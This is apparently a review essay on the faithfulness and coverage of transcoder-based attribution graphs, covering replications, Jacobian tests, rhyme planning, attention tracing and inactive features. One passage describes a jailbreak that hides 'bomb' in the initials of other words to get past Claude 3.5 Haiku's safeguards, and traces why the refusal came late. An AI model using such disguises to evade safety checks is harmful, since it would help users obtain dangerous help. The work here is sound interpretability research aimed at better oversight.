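These results seem to conflict with the many case studies in which interventions worked as expected. One likely reason is that the case studies test weaker predictions. Ameisen and colleagues call their own validation "very coarse". They usually perturb a whole group of features and check whether other groups go up or down. They also try a range of intervention layers and report the one with the largest effect. A faithful graph should let them predict the effect of changing any feature, at any layer, on any other feature.

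Picking the most favourable layer makes the effects look larger than a typical choice would. There is still a reason to try several layers, because changes that stop too early miss some of what the feature writes, and changes that stop too late hold fixed the layers that should respond. In the "DAG" example, most of the effect of the "Analytics" features passes through features in layer 13 and beyond, so the researchers expected the effect to shrink once the intervention extended past that point. Choosing the layer in advance from the graph would be a fairer test than using the layer that works best.

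Lindsey and colleagues put the most weight on the original model's outputs. Outputs are easy to interpret, and the method doesn't build in agreement there the way it builds in direct effects on features. This seems right, within limits. If changing a supposed "Texas" feature makes the model name another state's capital, the feature isn't just a pattern in the transcoder.

But an intervention can change the output as a graph predicts even when the graph leaves out a step. In the hand-built network, a first-layer feature of the CLT detects a whole combination of inputs. Suppressing what it writes to the first layer would disrupt the comparisons that the real second layer depends on. The original network's answer would then change as the CLT's graph predicts, even though the graph omits the second layer's step.

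*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a broader version of this criticism. It argues that researchers treat a transcoder as faithful when its outputs match the original's, and that matching outputs can't distinguish two mechanisms that behave alike in every test. This is unfair to Ameisen and colleagues, who define faithfulness by how the models respond to changes, but it applies to some later work. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLP layers of an image generator with transcoders and got qualitatively the same pictures on 512 prompts. It describes this result as "end-to-end faithfulness" and the transcoders as faithful enough for circuit analysis. Similar pictures are evidence that the transcoders reproduce the generator's outputs accurately, but the generator could still be using different steps to make them.

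### Independent tests and attempts at a remedy

Several groups have rebuilt the method since 2025 and, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, have reproduced many of the original findings. In *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, one of these groups, the interpretability company Goodfire, studied how GPT-2 works out that one number is greater than another, a task researchers had already analysed by other means. Goodfire concluded that CLTs find interesting structure, but saw hints that CLTs break mechanisms up differently from the model. The replications make it unlikely that the findings come from a quirk of Anthropic's software, but they can't rule out a bias that all CLTs share.

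A more direct test compares Jacobians. An MLP layer's Jacobian is a table of how much a slight change to each input number would change each output number. In Olah's toy model, the original's Jacobian shows each output depending only on its own input. The memorising feature makes three outputs depend on all three inputs, so comparing the Jacobians shows that the mechanism is wrong even though the outputs are correct.

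Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of transcoders and real MLP layers in Gemma 3 4B. In the layer they studied most closely, the similarity was only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The features that copy single neurons matched that score on their own, while all the others together reached only about 0.05. In two small CLTs for other models, the features that wrote most to later layers tended to resemble neurons least. The researchers take this as a preliminary sign that the connections across layers are unfaithful.

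However, a perfect score isn't a realistic target. A transcoder with 50 active features can respond to changes in at most 50 independent directions, while the real layer can respond to changes in many more. Olah adds that some of the real layer's response is a side effect of superposition that a good explanation should leave out. So a score of 0.3 doesn't mean that 70% of the explanation is false. The near-zero score for most features is more worrying, because those features supply many of the readable concepts that make the graphs useful.

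Researchers have begun to train for faithfulness directly. Olah added a penalty for any difference between the two Jacobians, estimated with little compute by comparing responses to random changes. In the toy model, this removed the memorising feature, but some other features remained slightly distorted. A transcoder can partly reduce the penalty without becoming more faithful, by learning features that are barely active but respond strongly to small changes. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) adds a bridging loss to training, which helps the transcoders' outputs work with the layers that follow. Without this loss, the reconstruction error stayed very low, but the model's predictions moved further from the original's when transcoders replaced its last few layers.

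Another approach is to build the substitute from different units. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, argues that transcoders "shatter" a computation into too many pieces. In arithmetic, a transcoder has separate features for facts such as 6 + 9 ending in 5, while other research suggests that models arrange numbers geometrically and add them with a few general operations. The paper's alternative, called a MOLT, uses units that each transform the incoming activations as a whole instead of just adding a fixed pattern. On 18L, MOLTs matched the real layers' Jacobians substantially better than transcoders did. Transcoders appeared to get worse as they grew, in line with Ameisen and colleagues' results, while MOLTs were more stable. However, MOLT graphs are harder to use, and some of the transforms have no clear interpretation. The researchers hadn't yet compared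 Jacobians on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model behind the best-known circuit-tracing results.

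## What share of prompts the graphs explained

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Most of the time, they couldn't read an account of the model's steps from the graph, and researchers need such an account before they can test whether the graph is faithful.

### How the researchers arrived at a quarter

Lindsey and colleagues judged their own graphs. They describe the successes as cases where they learned something interesting, but give no stricter rule for what counted as satisfying, and they say the success rate is difficult to quantify precisely. There doesn't seem to be a public list or count of the prompts they tried, and nobody outside the team seems to have rated the graphs.

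Another team could easily report a different rate from the same graphs. One researcher might be satisfied to see Texas features between Dallas and Austin, while another might also want to know why the model moved that information to the end of the sentence. How interesting a graph is also differs from how much it explains, since researchers could learn nothing new from a fairly complete graph that confirmed exactly what they expected.

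The quarter also comes from prompts the researchers chose, not from a random sample, and they call the cases they highlight "undoubtedly a biased sample". Their choices could have raised or lowered the rate. They knew what their tools could handle and concentrated on prompts simple enough to avoid large errors, which would make the rate higher than for prompts from real use. But they were also looking for behaviour that nobody had explained, such as planning, which is probably harder to trace than the next word of an ordinary sentence. Without the list, nobody can tell which effect was larger.

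A success usually covers only one or a few tokens of the model's output, so the one-quarter success rate doesn't show how much of a whole answer the researchers could have explained. The rate also isn't comparable with the 50% of tokens on which 18L's replacement model agreed with the original, because that test doesn't involve human understanding.

### When the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues list six conditions under which their methods give no insight:

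- The reasoning has no single decisive token. Models often reason over sentences or paragraphs, and it may be unclear which token to trace.
- The prompt is long. The researchers hadn't scaled the method beyond about a hundred tokens, and longer prompts can also produce more complicated graphs.
- The model's internal chain of reasoning is long. Tracing loses information at each step, and the losses compound.
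- The prompt is unusual, with obscure names or disguised language, so error nodes fill the graph.
- The question is why the model didn't do something, such as refuse a harmful request. By default, the graphs leave out inactive features.
- The output copies an earlier word. The graph then shows little more than an edge from that word to the output.

They add that the graphs often miss the interesting part of a computation when it depends on how the model directs its attention.

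These conditions rule out much of what people use models for. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, collected 300 failures of a small open model on GAIA2, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents. The inputs averaged 12,374 tokens, more than a hundred times the length that Lindsey and colleagues could trace. Nobody could produce graphs for inputs this long with the 2025 method, so its success rate on them was effectively zero.

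The conditions also overlap with the cases an overseer would most want to examine. A model that misleads a user over several paragraphs may never produce one decisive token. When a disguised request gets past a model's safeguards, the overseer wants to know why the model didn't refuse. Even when a model only copies one name from a prompt full of names, it has to select that name somehow, and the edge in the graph doesn't explain how.

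### What an explained prompt leaves out

Even a successful graph covers only a small part of what the model did. Lindsey and colleagues claim only that the mechanisms they describe exist in particular examples, and they expect those examples to involve other mechanisms they don't see. In almost every prompt they studied, the model used several parallel routes to the answer. The graphs they chose to publish still contain significant contributions from error nodes.

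One arithmetic example shows how a good explanation can be incomplete. Claude 3.5 Haiku was completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and it predicted a publication year of 1995. The graph contains a feature that the researchers already knew from ordinary sums, for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The volume number ends in 6, and 1959, the year before the journal was founded, ends in 9. Their sum is 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected.

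This account convincingly explains how the model got the last digit, but not how it recognised that a list of references called for addition or worked out what to add. The paper leaves those questions for future work. An overseer may care about them at least as much as about the sum, because a model's safety depends on when it uses an ability as well as how the ability works.

The share of prompts explained is therefore much larger than the share of computation explained. Suppose each successful graph explained a tenth of the computation behind its token, and the other graphs explained none. A success rate of 25% would then mean that the graphs explained 2.5% of the computation. Nobody knows the real proportion, and it surely varies from prompt to prompt.

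### Planned words in half the poems

The poems are among the best-known successes, and they also show how hard it is to interpret a graph with something missing. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have improvised, looking for a rhyme only when it reached the last word, or it might have picked the rhyme first and written towards it. The researchers expected improvisation.

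The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break, before the second line had begun. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", and those features later promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line. To test this, the researchers suppressed the features for both words and switched on a "green" feature from another poem. They tried this at different tokens, one at a time, and it affected the final word only when done at the line break.

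The plan also influenced the words in between. A second graph, for the word "like", showed the "rabbit" features promoting comparisons, which gave the model a way to reach its rhyme. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model restructured the line to lead up to "habit". For this poem, the evidence of planning is strong because the interventions changed what the original model wrote in several ways that fit the graph.

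The researchers then took a random sample of 25 poems and injected the "rabbit" and "green" features at the planning position. In 70% of cases, the model ended its line with the injected word. A poem about a bot named Claude, for example, continued "who tried to be helpful and green". 70% of 25 isn't a whole number, so they presumably counted 50 attempts, of which 35 worked. The scoring may have been slightly generous, because one of the "rabbit" lines printed among the successes ends in "hare".

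This is one of the paper's few results from a random sample, so it supports a broader claim than a single case study does. In most poems, a word placed at the line break can control how the next line ends. But the researchers supplied that word, so the result doesn't show how often the model chooses one for itself.

The researchers looked for the model's own plans in a set of poems and found planned-word features about half the time. For the other half, they suggest that the model may not always plan, or that the transcoder may lack features for the planned words.

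The graphs can't settle how often the model plans. If the model plans in a share *p* of poems, and the transcoder has the right features for a share *d* of those plans, researchers will find planned words in *p* × *d* of the poems. If they find them in half of the poems, the model may plan half the time with a transcoder that captures every plan, or it may equally well plan every time with a transcoder that misses half the plans. An overseer looking for hidden plans would be fairly safe relying on the graphs in the first case, but badly misinformed in the second.

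The injection experiment is slight evidence for missing features, since the model could use a plan at the line break in more than half of the poems. However, a strong artificial signal might work even in poems where the model would normally have improvised. A better test would detect plans without relying on the transcoder's features. Only Anthropic could run it on Haiku, but other researchers have run such tests on open models.

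### Planning in open models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, point out that the evidence for Claude consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, which outsiders can't reproduce. They tested 23 versions of open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, using a simpler method called steering. For example, they averaged a model's internal activity at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain" and subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick". Adding this difference at the end of a new first line should push the model from rhyming with "sick" to rhyming with "pain".

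Nearly all the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed at all, with exceptions among the weakest. To see whether the models also chose earlier words to lead up to the rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. For example, they tested whether a model given only "And stood for years, enduring every" would still choose a word like "trick". Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal, even in models with 1 billion parameters.

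Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard in their study of five Qwen-3 models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. To count as planning, an internal representation must cause the model to write a particular later word or concept, and also to write something that prepares for that word or concept. The largest model met this standard on a simple task. After "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" led it to write "an" rather than "a".

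Hanna and Ameisen's results for couplets were different. They traced up to 100 successful rhymes per model, many more poems than Lindsey and colleagues describe in detail. The larger models typically started the second line with little planning and took the rhyme sound from the first line near the end. Changing the rhyme features made the larger models produce the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words before it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. Features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" before the model wrote "in the night", appeared in a small minority of couplets.

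The two studies disagree about some models in the same family, mostly because their criteria for planning differ. Maar and colleagues count a slight lean towards a rhyming sound, even if the model hasn't chosen a word and built the line around it. The low count of planned-word features in Qwen-3 has the same two possible explanations as the missing half of Haiku's poems, because Hanna and Ameisen also rely on transcoders. Their steering results make an absence of long-range planning more likely, but their automatic rule for finding rhyme features missed some.

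Finding a planned word inside a model doesn't prove that the model uses it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict a couplet's final word from the model's activity at the line break. The classifiers worked well on the largest Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested. Ma and Rui then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in 63% of samples at the most effective layer. The other models almost never switched, because they took the rhyme directly from the last word of the first line.

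Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts for the main comparison, so the 63% is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%. The contrast between models is better supported, because Maar and colleagues, using steering, also found that the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) tested a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, on the same line about the carrot. Gemma answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes as well as Haiku's line. But the study found no sign that Gemma had planned the rhyme, and suppressing the "habit" features didn't change the words before "habit". The study's working hypothesis is that Gemma improvised. Since a model can evidently rhyme without planning, Haiku may have improvised some of the poems in which Lindsey and colleagues found no planned words, but how many is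 still unknown.

### Success rates since 2025

No one seems to have published a comparable rate for another model or a larger set of prompts. In their joint report with other organisations, Lindsey and colleagues count more than 7,000 graphs that people had generated on Neuronpedia, but this doesn't show how many explained anything. The later rates cover narrower questions.

Patel and colleagues achieved a high rate on two-step questions, 97 out of 100, but they built those prompts to require a step that earlier researchers had already identified. They also searched a much broader sample of Wikipedia snippets, after filtering out stop words and very predictable tokens. Of the ten graphs reviewed, they found two interesting. In one, Gemma-2-2B was completing the name of an Academy Award, and separate groups of features promoted several award categories at once. Neither two in ten nor two in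 1,000 is a success rate, because a language model had already selected the ten for being interesting and nobody reviewed the other 990.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tested whether labelled features control Gemma-2-2B's answers to four types of two-step question. For each pair of items, they suppressed the features for one and amplified those for the other, as in the swap of Texas for California. A swap succeeded if the model's continuation contained the first piece of the new answer.

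| Question | Pairs | Successful swaps | With random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The rule was lenient because Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of features for each pair, adjusted the strength when a swap failed, and kept the best result. Random features rarely succeeded despite similar opportunities, so the labels clearly identify something that matters. But a successful swap shows only that researchers can change an answer, not that they understand how the model reached it.

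The rate varies by a factor of four between the rows, even though all four questions are short and have the same two-step form, and the model and transcoder are the same. A single rate for "prompts" would therefore depend heavily on the mix of prompts tested. This is another reason not to apply the one-quarter rate for Haiku to prompts that Lindsey and colleagues didn't try.

Tan and colleagues come closest to starting from a defined set of realistic cases. They collected 926 failures by small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks covering instruction following, agentic tasks, mathematics and coding. Their graphs are a different kind, which trace how strongly the model's internal states at each layer favoured a wrong token over a better one and use no transcoders.

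A failure qualified for analysis only if the researchers could find the token where the answer first went wrong and a replacement that corrected the model's course. The model also had to prefer the wrong token by odds of at least 2.7 to 1. About 196 of the 926 failures qualified, with the share ranging from 17% to 41% depending on the benchmark. Nearly four-fifths were therefore excluded before anyone tried to explain them, often because they lacked the single decisive token that Lindsey and colleagues also need. The researchers chose strict criteria to get clean cases, so some of the excluded failures might have been usable under looser ones.

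The researchers analysed the remaining cases by hand, and two of them independently verified the findings. On three of the benchmarks, they could explain most cases just by measuring how much each word of the input counted for or against the error. In one case, a model told to avoid commas used one anyway because it gave the word "commas" too little weight. This diagnosis is useful but much shallower than the account of the rabbit poem. In mathematics, a substantial fraction of cases remained unexplained even with a graph. For example, one model correctly began the value of 1.0175²⁰ as 1.4 but then wrote 0 instead of 1 as the next digit, and the graph didn't show why.

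## What the graphs omit: attention and inactive features

An attribution graph can score well for completeness and still leave out the step a researcher most wanted to see. The 2025 method takes the model's attention patterns as given, so its graphs don't explain how the model computed them. The graphs also show only active features. Both omissions are by design, and a larger transcoder wouldn't fix them.

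### What attention moves and where it looks

Each attention head does two jobs. Its QK circuit does the first, which is to determine which positions the head reads from. At every position, the head computes a query, which roughly describes the information to find, and a key, which roughly describes what that position contains. The attention score between two positions is high when the query at the later one matches the key at the earlier one. The softmax formula then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1.

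An attention head's OV ("output" and "value") circuit is the fixed matrix that determines what information the head moves. The head's attention shares set how much it takes from each position.

The 2025 graphs trace OV circuits but not QK circuits, because the local replacement model holds attention patterns fixed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) lists the same restriction for transcoder attributions in general. Each edge also adds up the routes through all the heads, so a researcher can't tell which heads carried the information.

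This omission matters little when the interesting step happens in the MLP layers, and Ameisen and colleagues chose their case studies with that in mind. They also found many prompts on which it made their graphs "essentially useless".

### Aunt Sally and the Second World War

One of these prompts is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from "Sally" features on the earlier word straight to the output. This shows that the model produced "Sally" because the name was in the prompt, but not why it copied the name rather than another word in the prompt, such as "visiting" or "sad".

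Researchers already knew a likely answer from much smaller models. Some attention heads, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it. Here the current word is "Aunt", and "Sally" followed it last time. Earlier methods could reveal this mechanism in a two-layer model with no MLP layers, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph might count as "a kind of regression".

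The missing step is much harder to guess in the other example. A user asks in what year the Second World War ended and offers three options: (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers B. The graph traces this answer to a feature active on the text after "(B)" and to the letter itself. It doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right, which is the point of the question, so a lucky guess could have produced much the same graph.

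The researchers searched manually and found three features that are active on the correct option of multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial part. They suspected that, at the end of the prompt, the model attends to an option with a "correct answer" feature and copies its letter, but they could not test this with the graph.

Fixed attention can also mislead someone about a model's safeguards. Anthropic's researchers studied a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around those safeguards, that hides the word "bomb" in the initials of other words. Haiku spells out the word and starts to comply, then begins its next sentence with "However" and refuses. In the graph, features for the start of a new sentence appeared to help produce "However". When the researchers suppressed these features and held the attention patterns fixed, the model mostly refused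 outright, without the "However". When they let the attention patterns respond, it kept complying. The features therefore matter for the refusal, but they act largely through attention, so the experiment with fixed patterns wrongly suggested that the model would still refuse with them suppressed.

### Attributing attention to pairs of features

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, described a way to fill this gap. It relies on the formula for a head's attention score, before softmax:

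score(q, k) = x_qᵀ · W_QK · x_k

Here x_q is the residual stream at the query position, x_k is the residual stream at the key position (the position being attended to), and W_QK is a fixed matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. The formula is bilinear, so doubling either x_q or x_k doubles the score.

Each residual stream is approximately a sum of features, so the researchers write it as the features' activations times their directions, plus a constant bias and an error. Multiplying out the formula gives

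score(q, k) = Σ_i Σ_j a_i · a_j · (v_iᵀ · W_QK · v_j) + terms with biases and errors

where a_i and v_i are the activation and direction of a feature on the query side, and a_j and v_j are those of a feature on the key side. Every pair of features gets its own term. If a "first name" feature has an activation of 2, a "title before a name" feature has an activation of 3, and the bracket for this pair is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. Other pairs may lower it. Together with the bias and error terms, the pairs add up to exactly the score that the head computed.

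To find out which heads to examine, the researchers also calculate each head's share of an edge, which they call its loading. For an edge from feature s to feature t, the loading of head h is

a_s · a_t · (v_tᵀ · O_h · V_h · v_s) · attention_h(s, t)

The bracketed term is the OV part, which measures how much of s the head would turn into t if all its attention were on the position of s. The last factor is the actual share of the head's attention on that position. A researcher can start from an edge, pick the heads with the largest loadings, and list the pairs of features that made those heads attend where they did.

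### What the pairs revealed

On the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that retrieve "Sally" attend both to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues tested this by removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only from the input those heads used to compute their attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and named generic aunts. They had to alter 3–10% of the heads to get this result, probably because other heads compensate when some stop attending to "Sally". When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, altering fewer than half as many heads was enough.

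The method also showed how "Sally" came to be marked as an aunt's name. Other heads attend from a first name back to a title such as "Aunt" or "Mr." and copy the title to it. Together, the two steps form an induction mechanism, though it uses the kind of name as well as the exact word.

For the question about the war, the attention heads that fetch the letter B always favour correct answers, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a choice between options. When the researchers suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B and switched them on at A or C, the model's answer changed accordingly. This is good evidence for the part of their earlier guess about where the model attends.

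The researchers' most surprising result comes from asking Haiku to answer yes or no to whether a banana is yellow. Some heads, which they call concordance heads, attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, while discordance heads do so when they clash. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

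Whether the banana in the statement is yellow or red, the features that judge the statement receive input from rather similar features on the word "banana". The main difference is which attention heads carry that input, and the 2025 graphs don't show this because they add all the heads together. The same heads also seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23, apparently by detecting that 18 and 23 are 5 apart. Haiku seems able to judge an answer without first producing the right one, though Kamath and colleagues call this conclusion preliminary.

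### What the repair costs and still leaves out

The number of feature pairs grows with the square of the number of features. With 100 active features at each position, a head has 10,000 feature pairs for every two positions it compares. A prompt of 100 tokens has 5,050 pairs of positions, counting each position with itself, so a single head has about 50 million feature pairs. Most are negligible, and sorting them by size helps, but even the important ones can reflect several unrelated reasons for attending to a token. In a version of the prompt with "Aunt Mary Sue", one group of feature pairs matched "Mary" with the word after "Mary", while another matched names of aunts with each other.

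A position's score doesn't determine its share of attention either, because the share also depends on the other positions' scores. Suppose a head gives "Sally" a score of 3 and the only alternative a score of 1. Softmax then gives "Sally" 88% of the attention. If the alternative's score rose to 3, "Sally" would get 50%, even though its own score and all the pairs contributing to it were the same. A full explanation therefore has to cover why the head didn't attend more to other positions. The necessary numbers are available, but Kamath and colleagues still have to find the important inhibitory effects by hand. They also ignore word order, which probably matters when a prompt mentions several aunts.

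Computing the head loadings required a larger compromise. A contribution between two distant layers can pass through many different sequences of heads, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of layers. With ten heads per layer and the option of skipping any layer, five layers allow 11⁵ routes, or about 161,000. To limit every edge to one layer of attention, the researchers stopped using transcoders and instead split the residual stream into features at each layer. Effects through the MLP layers are then no longer linear, so an attribution may hold only for the prompt in question or be impossible to interpret. They tried two alternatives that avoid this problem, but errors built up across the layers and error nodes dominated the graphs.

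In the question about the war, the "correct answer" features appear to come from features for 1945 as the end of the war, combined with features for the war's end in the question, but error nodes also hide how the model combines them. An overseer would now know that Haiku attended to the option it had marked as correct, but little more than before about how it identified that option.

### Replacing the attention layers

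Sorting through pairs leaves the original heads in place, but researchers have also tried to replace attention layers with something easier to read, as transcoders replace MLP layers. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe several attempts at Anthropic, which they ask readers to treat like preliminary results from a lab meeting. They trained a layer with many simple heads to imitate one of the model's attention layers. A few of these heads had clear functions, such as induction, but the team couldn't solve some problems with the training.

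A more successful design, the multi-token transcoder, has features that move information from one position to another. But it borrows the original model's attention patterns, so it can show what moves and where, but not why. So far it has been most useful as evidence about how models use attention. With each feature restricted to a single head, the transcoder needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. A related experiment found that describing two layers jointly took about half as many active features as describing them separately. Both results suggest that models spread a single attention task over several heads and layers, as they spread concepts over neurons, so individual heads may be the wrong units to explain.

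The team also trained features to reproduce the attention patterns themselves, but struggled to get the normalised error down to about 25% with a reasonable number of active features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more features didn't improve it.

Others have made more progress with low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, introduced in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025). A Lorsa feature is a very small attention head. It computes its own attention pattern but reads just one number from each position and writes along one fixed direction. Only a few Lorsa features are active at a time. For a two-layer transformer, with Lorsa replacing attention and transcoders replacing the MLPs, the paper reports a clear graph of induction, including the matching step missing from the Aunt Sally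 graph. It reports nothing more interesting, which it attributes to the limited abilities of such a small model.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applied the same combination to Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays at grandmaster level even without searching ahead. In one position, White can give checkmate at once with the queen, but the program gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. The researchers traced the checkmate's low probability to features that put too much weight on defending around another pawn. Three chess players also rated how consistent the features' active squares were, from 1 to 5. Lorsa features averaged 3.73, compared with 4.15 for transcoder features and 2.05 for ordinary neurons.

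Their edges also differ from those of the 2025 graphs. To measure an edge, they suppress a feature, let the rest of the computation run normally and record how later features change. Attention patterns can change in response, so the measurement includes effects through QK circuits.

Extending these methods from a two-layer transformer to a language model of useful size came later. When Neuronpedia hosted its survey of circuit research in 2025, nobody had reproduced the attention extension on an open model. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the site could generate graphs with both kinds of replacement for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The transcoders and Lorsa features came from OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University. For each Lorsa feature, the graph lists the pairs of features that made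 it attend from one position to another, so the graph combines a replacement for attention with an explanation of where attention goes.

No one seems to have published a comparison of completeness or replacement scores with and without these additions, on Qwen3-1.7B or any other model. Lin, Jin and colleagues report a different measure, how well their features reconstruct each layer's output, which is worst for attention in the middle layers.

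Such a comparison would also be difficult to interpret. The existing scores count an edge through fixed attention as fully explained. The edge from "Sally" to the output raises its graph's completeness score, even though the graph doesn't show why the model attended to that token. A replacement for attention would add its own errors to the graph as new error nodes, so the score could fall even as the graph explained more. A fair comparison would have to count the unexplained attention in the old graphs as error too.

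In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) made attention easier to explain by changing the model itself. They trained GPT-2 and OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to use as few attention connections as possible while keeping their predictions almost as good. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections, and its prediction loss rose from 3.48 to 3.50. OLMo kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to 2.29. The circuits needed to explain particular tasks had up to four times fewer heads and up to a hundred times fewer edges.

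That is a large gain in readability for a small loss in performance, but the result explains the retrained model, so an overseer could use it if the developer deployed that model. It would be much weaker evidence about the original, which may do the same tasks differently. The researchers also trained on short passages, of 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo, so it is unclear how well the approach would work on the long inputs people now give models.

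### When a feature's absence explains the answer

Even if attribution graphs fully explained attention, they would still omit inactive features and the inputs that suppressed them. Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives +3 from the form of a question and −5 from features for a famous name. The total is −2, so the feature is inactive. The graph shows neither the feature nor the −5, even though the −5 is why the model answered.

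Anthropic's researchers found a circuit of this kind when they studied hallucination, in which a model makes up facts. They asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays, and the model apologised for not being able to answer. The graph traces the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. Features that are active in any conversation between a user and an assistant activate this group, so declining to answer appears to be the model's default. Features for unfamiliar names activate it further.

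When the researchers asked about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball". Features for known names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, which were inactive or weaker than on the Batkin prompt. A default graph of the Jordan prompt could show how the model got from Jordan to basketball, but it would leave out any "can't answer" features that were inactive. The researchers could see the suppression because they already knew from the Batkin prompt which features to look for.

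Switching on the known-name and known-answer features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. But the interventions had to be quite strong, and switching on the features for unfamiliar names didn't make the model decline to answer about Jordan. The circuit is probably real but only part of the mechanism.

Features found this way can also explain a mistake that Haiku made without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a well-known one that he didn't write. Several of the known-name features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active. Suppressing them strengthened the "can't answer" features and eventually made the model decline. The known-name features seem to have responded to Karpathy's name and suppressed Haiku's default refusal, even though the model lacked the answer.

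### Why paired prompts need a hypothesis

The two Michaels are a useful comparison because someone already suspected that a name's familiarity matters. Two prompts about different famous athletes probably wouldn't have revealed the circuit. For every feature that is active on a token, Haiku's transcoder has more than 100,000 inactive ones. Ameisen and colleagues can add any of these to a graph once they have a reason to, but they acknowledge that this partly gives up the method's main advantage of letting researchers explore without a hypothesis.

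The jailbreak shows that an overseer may need to know what behavior is missing before they can find out why. Haiku spelled out "BOMB" but didn't refuse until a sentence later, and the graph couldn't explain the delay. The researchers had to look for refusal features, and found two that were active at only about 30% and 10% of their strength on a direct request. They guessed that the model hadn't yet connected the bomb with the request to make something. When they strongly activated a "make a bomb" feature at that point, the model could refuse immediately. The investigation succeeded, but the researchers began it knowing that a refusal was missing.

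To reduce the need for such guesses, Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for features that are "one ablation away" from being active, which would switch on if a researcher removed a single active feature. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) later measured this kind of switching in Pythia models with 70 million and 160 million parameters, using sparse autoencoders that keep only the 16 or 32 highest-scoring features at each position. Removing one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74–89% of cases, and the features that switched on or off accounted for most of the total change.

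The ordinary graph misses these switches. Li corrects it by applying the predicted change to the scores of all features, active or not, and then selecting the highest ones again. On one pair of layers, this reduced the median error in predicted activations from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. Yet the corrected graph was worse than the ordinary one at predicting changes in the model's choice of verb form. Many of the switches may therefore have little effect on the model's output.

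The results also depend on how the autoencoder selects its features. When it kept every feature with a positive score, features that crossed zero accounted for only 5% of the change, because they grew gradually from zero. If features must reach a cutoff, they jump to a substantial value as soon as they pass it. Anthropic's JumpReLU features also jump at their thresholds, so a search for nearly active features in Haiku might find many candidates that matter little.

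Searching for inactive features that a single ablation would activate could also miss important ones. Suppose a warning feature receives +3 from a dangerous request and −5 from each of two other features. Removing either of the two leaves the total at −2, so the warning feature stays inactive and the search misses it. Trying every combination of two or more removals quickly becomes impractical.

### Which omissions better tools could fix

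The graphs' missing account of attention looks mostly like an engineering problem. The run contains every query, key and score, and pairs of features account for the scores exactly, apart from the errors. Researchers need ways to search the pairs with less compute, and replacements that can follow computation spread over several heads. Because positions compete for a head's attention, there is also the question of why it didn't attend elsewhere, but the alternatives are the other positions in the prompt, and a program can check all of them.

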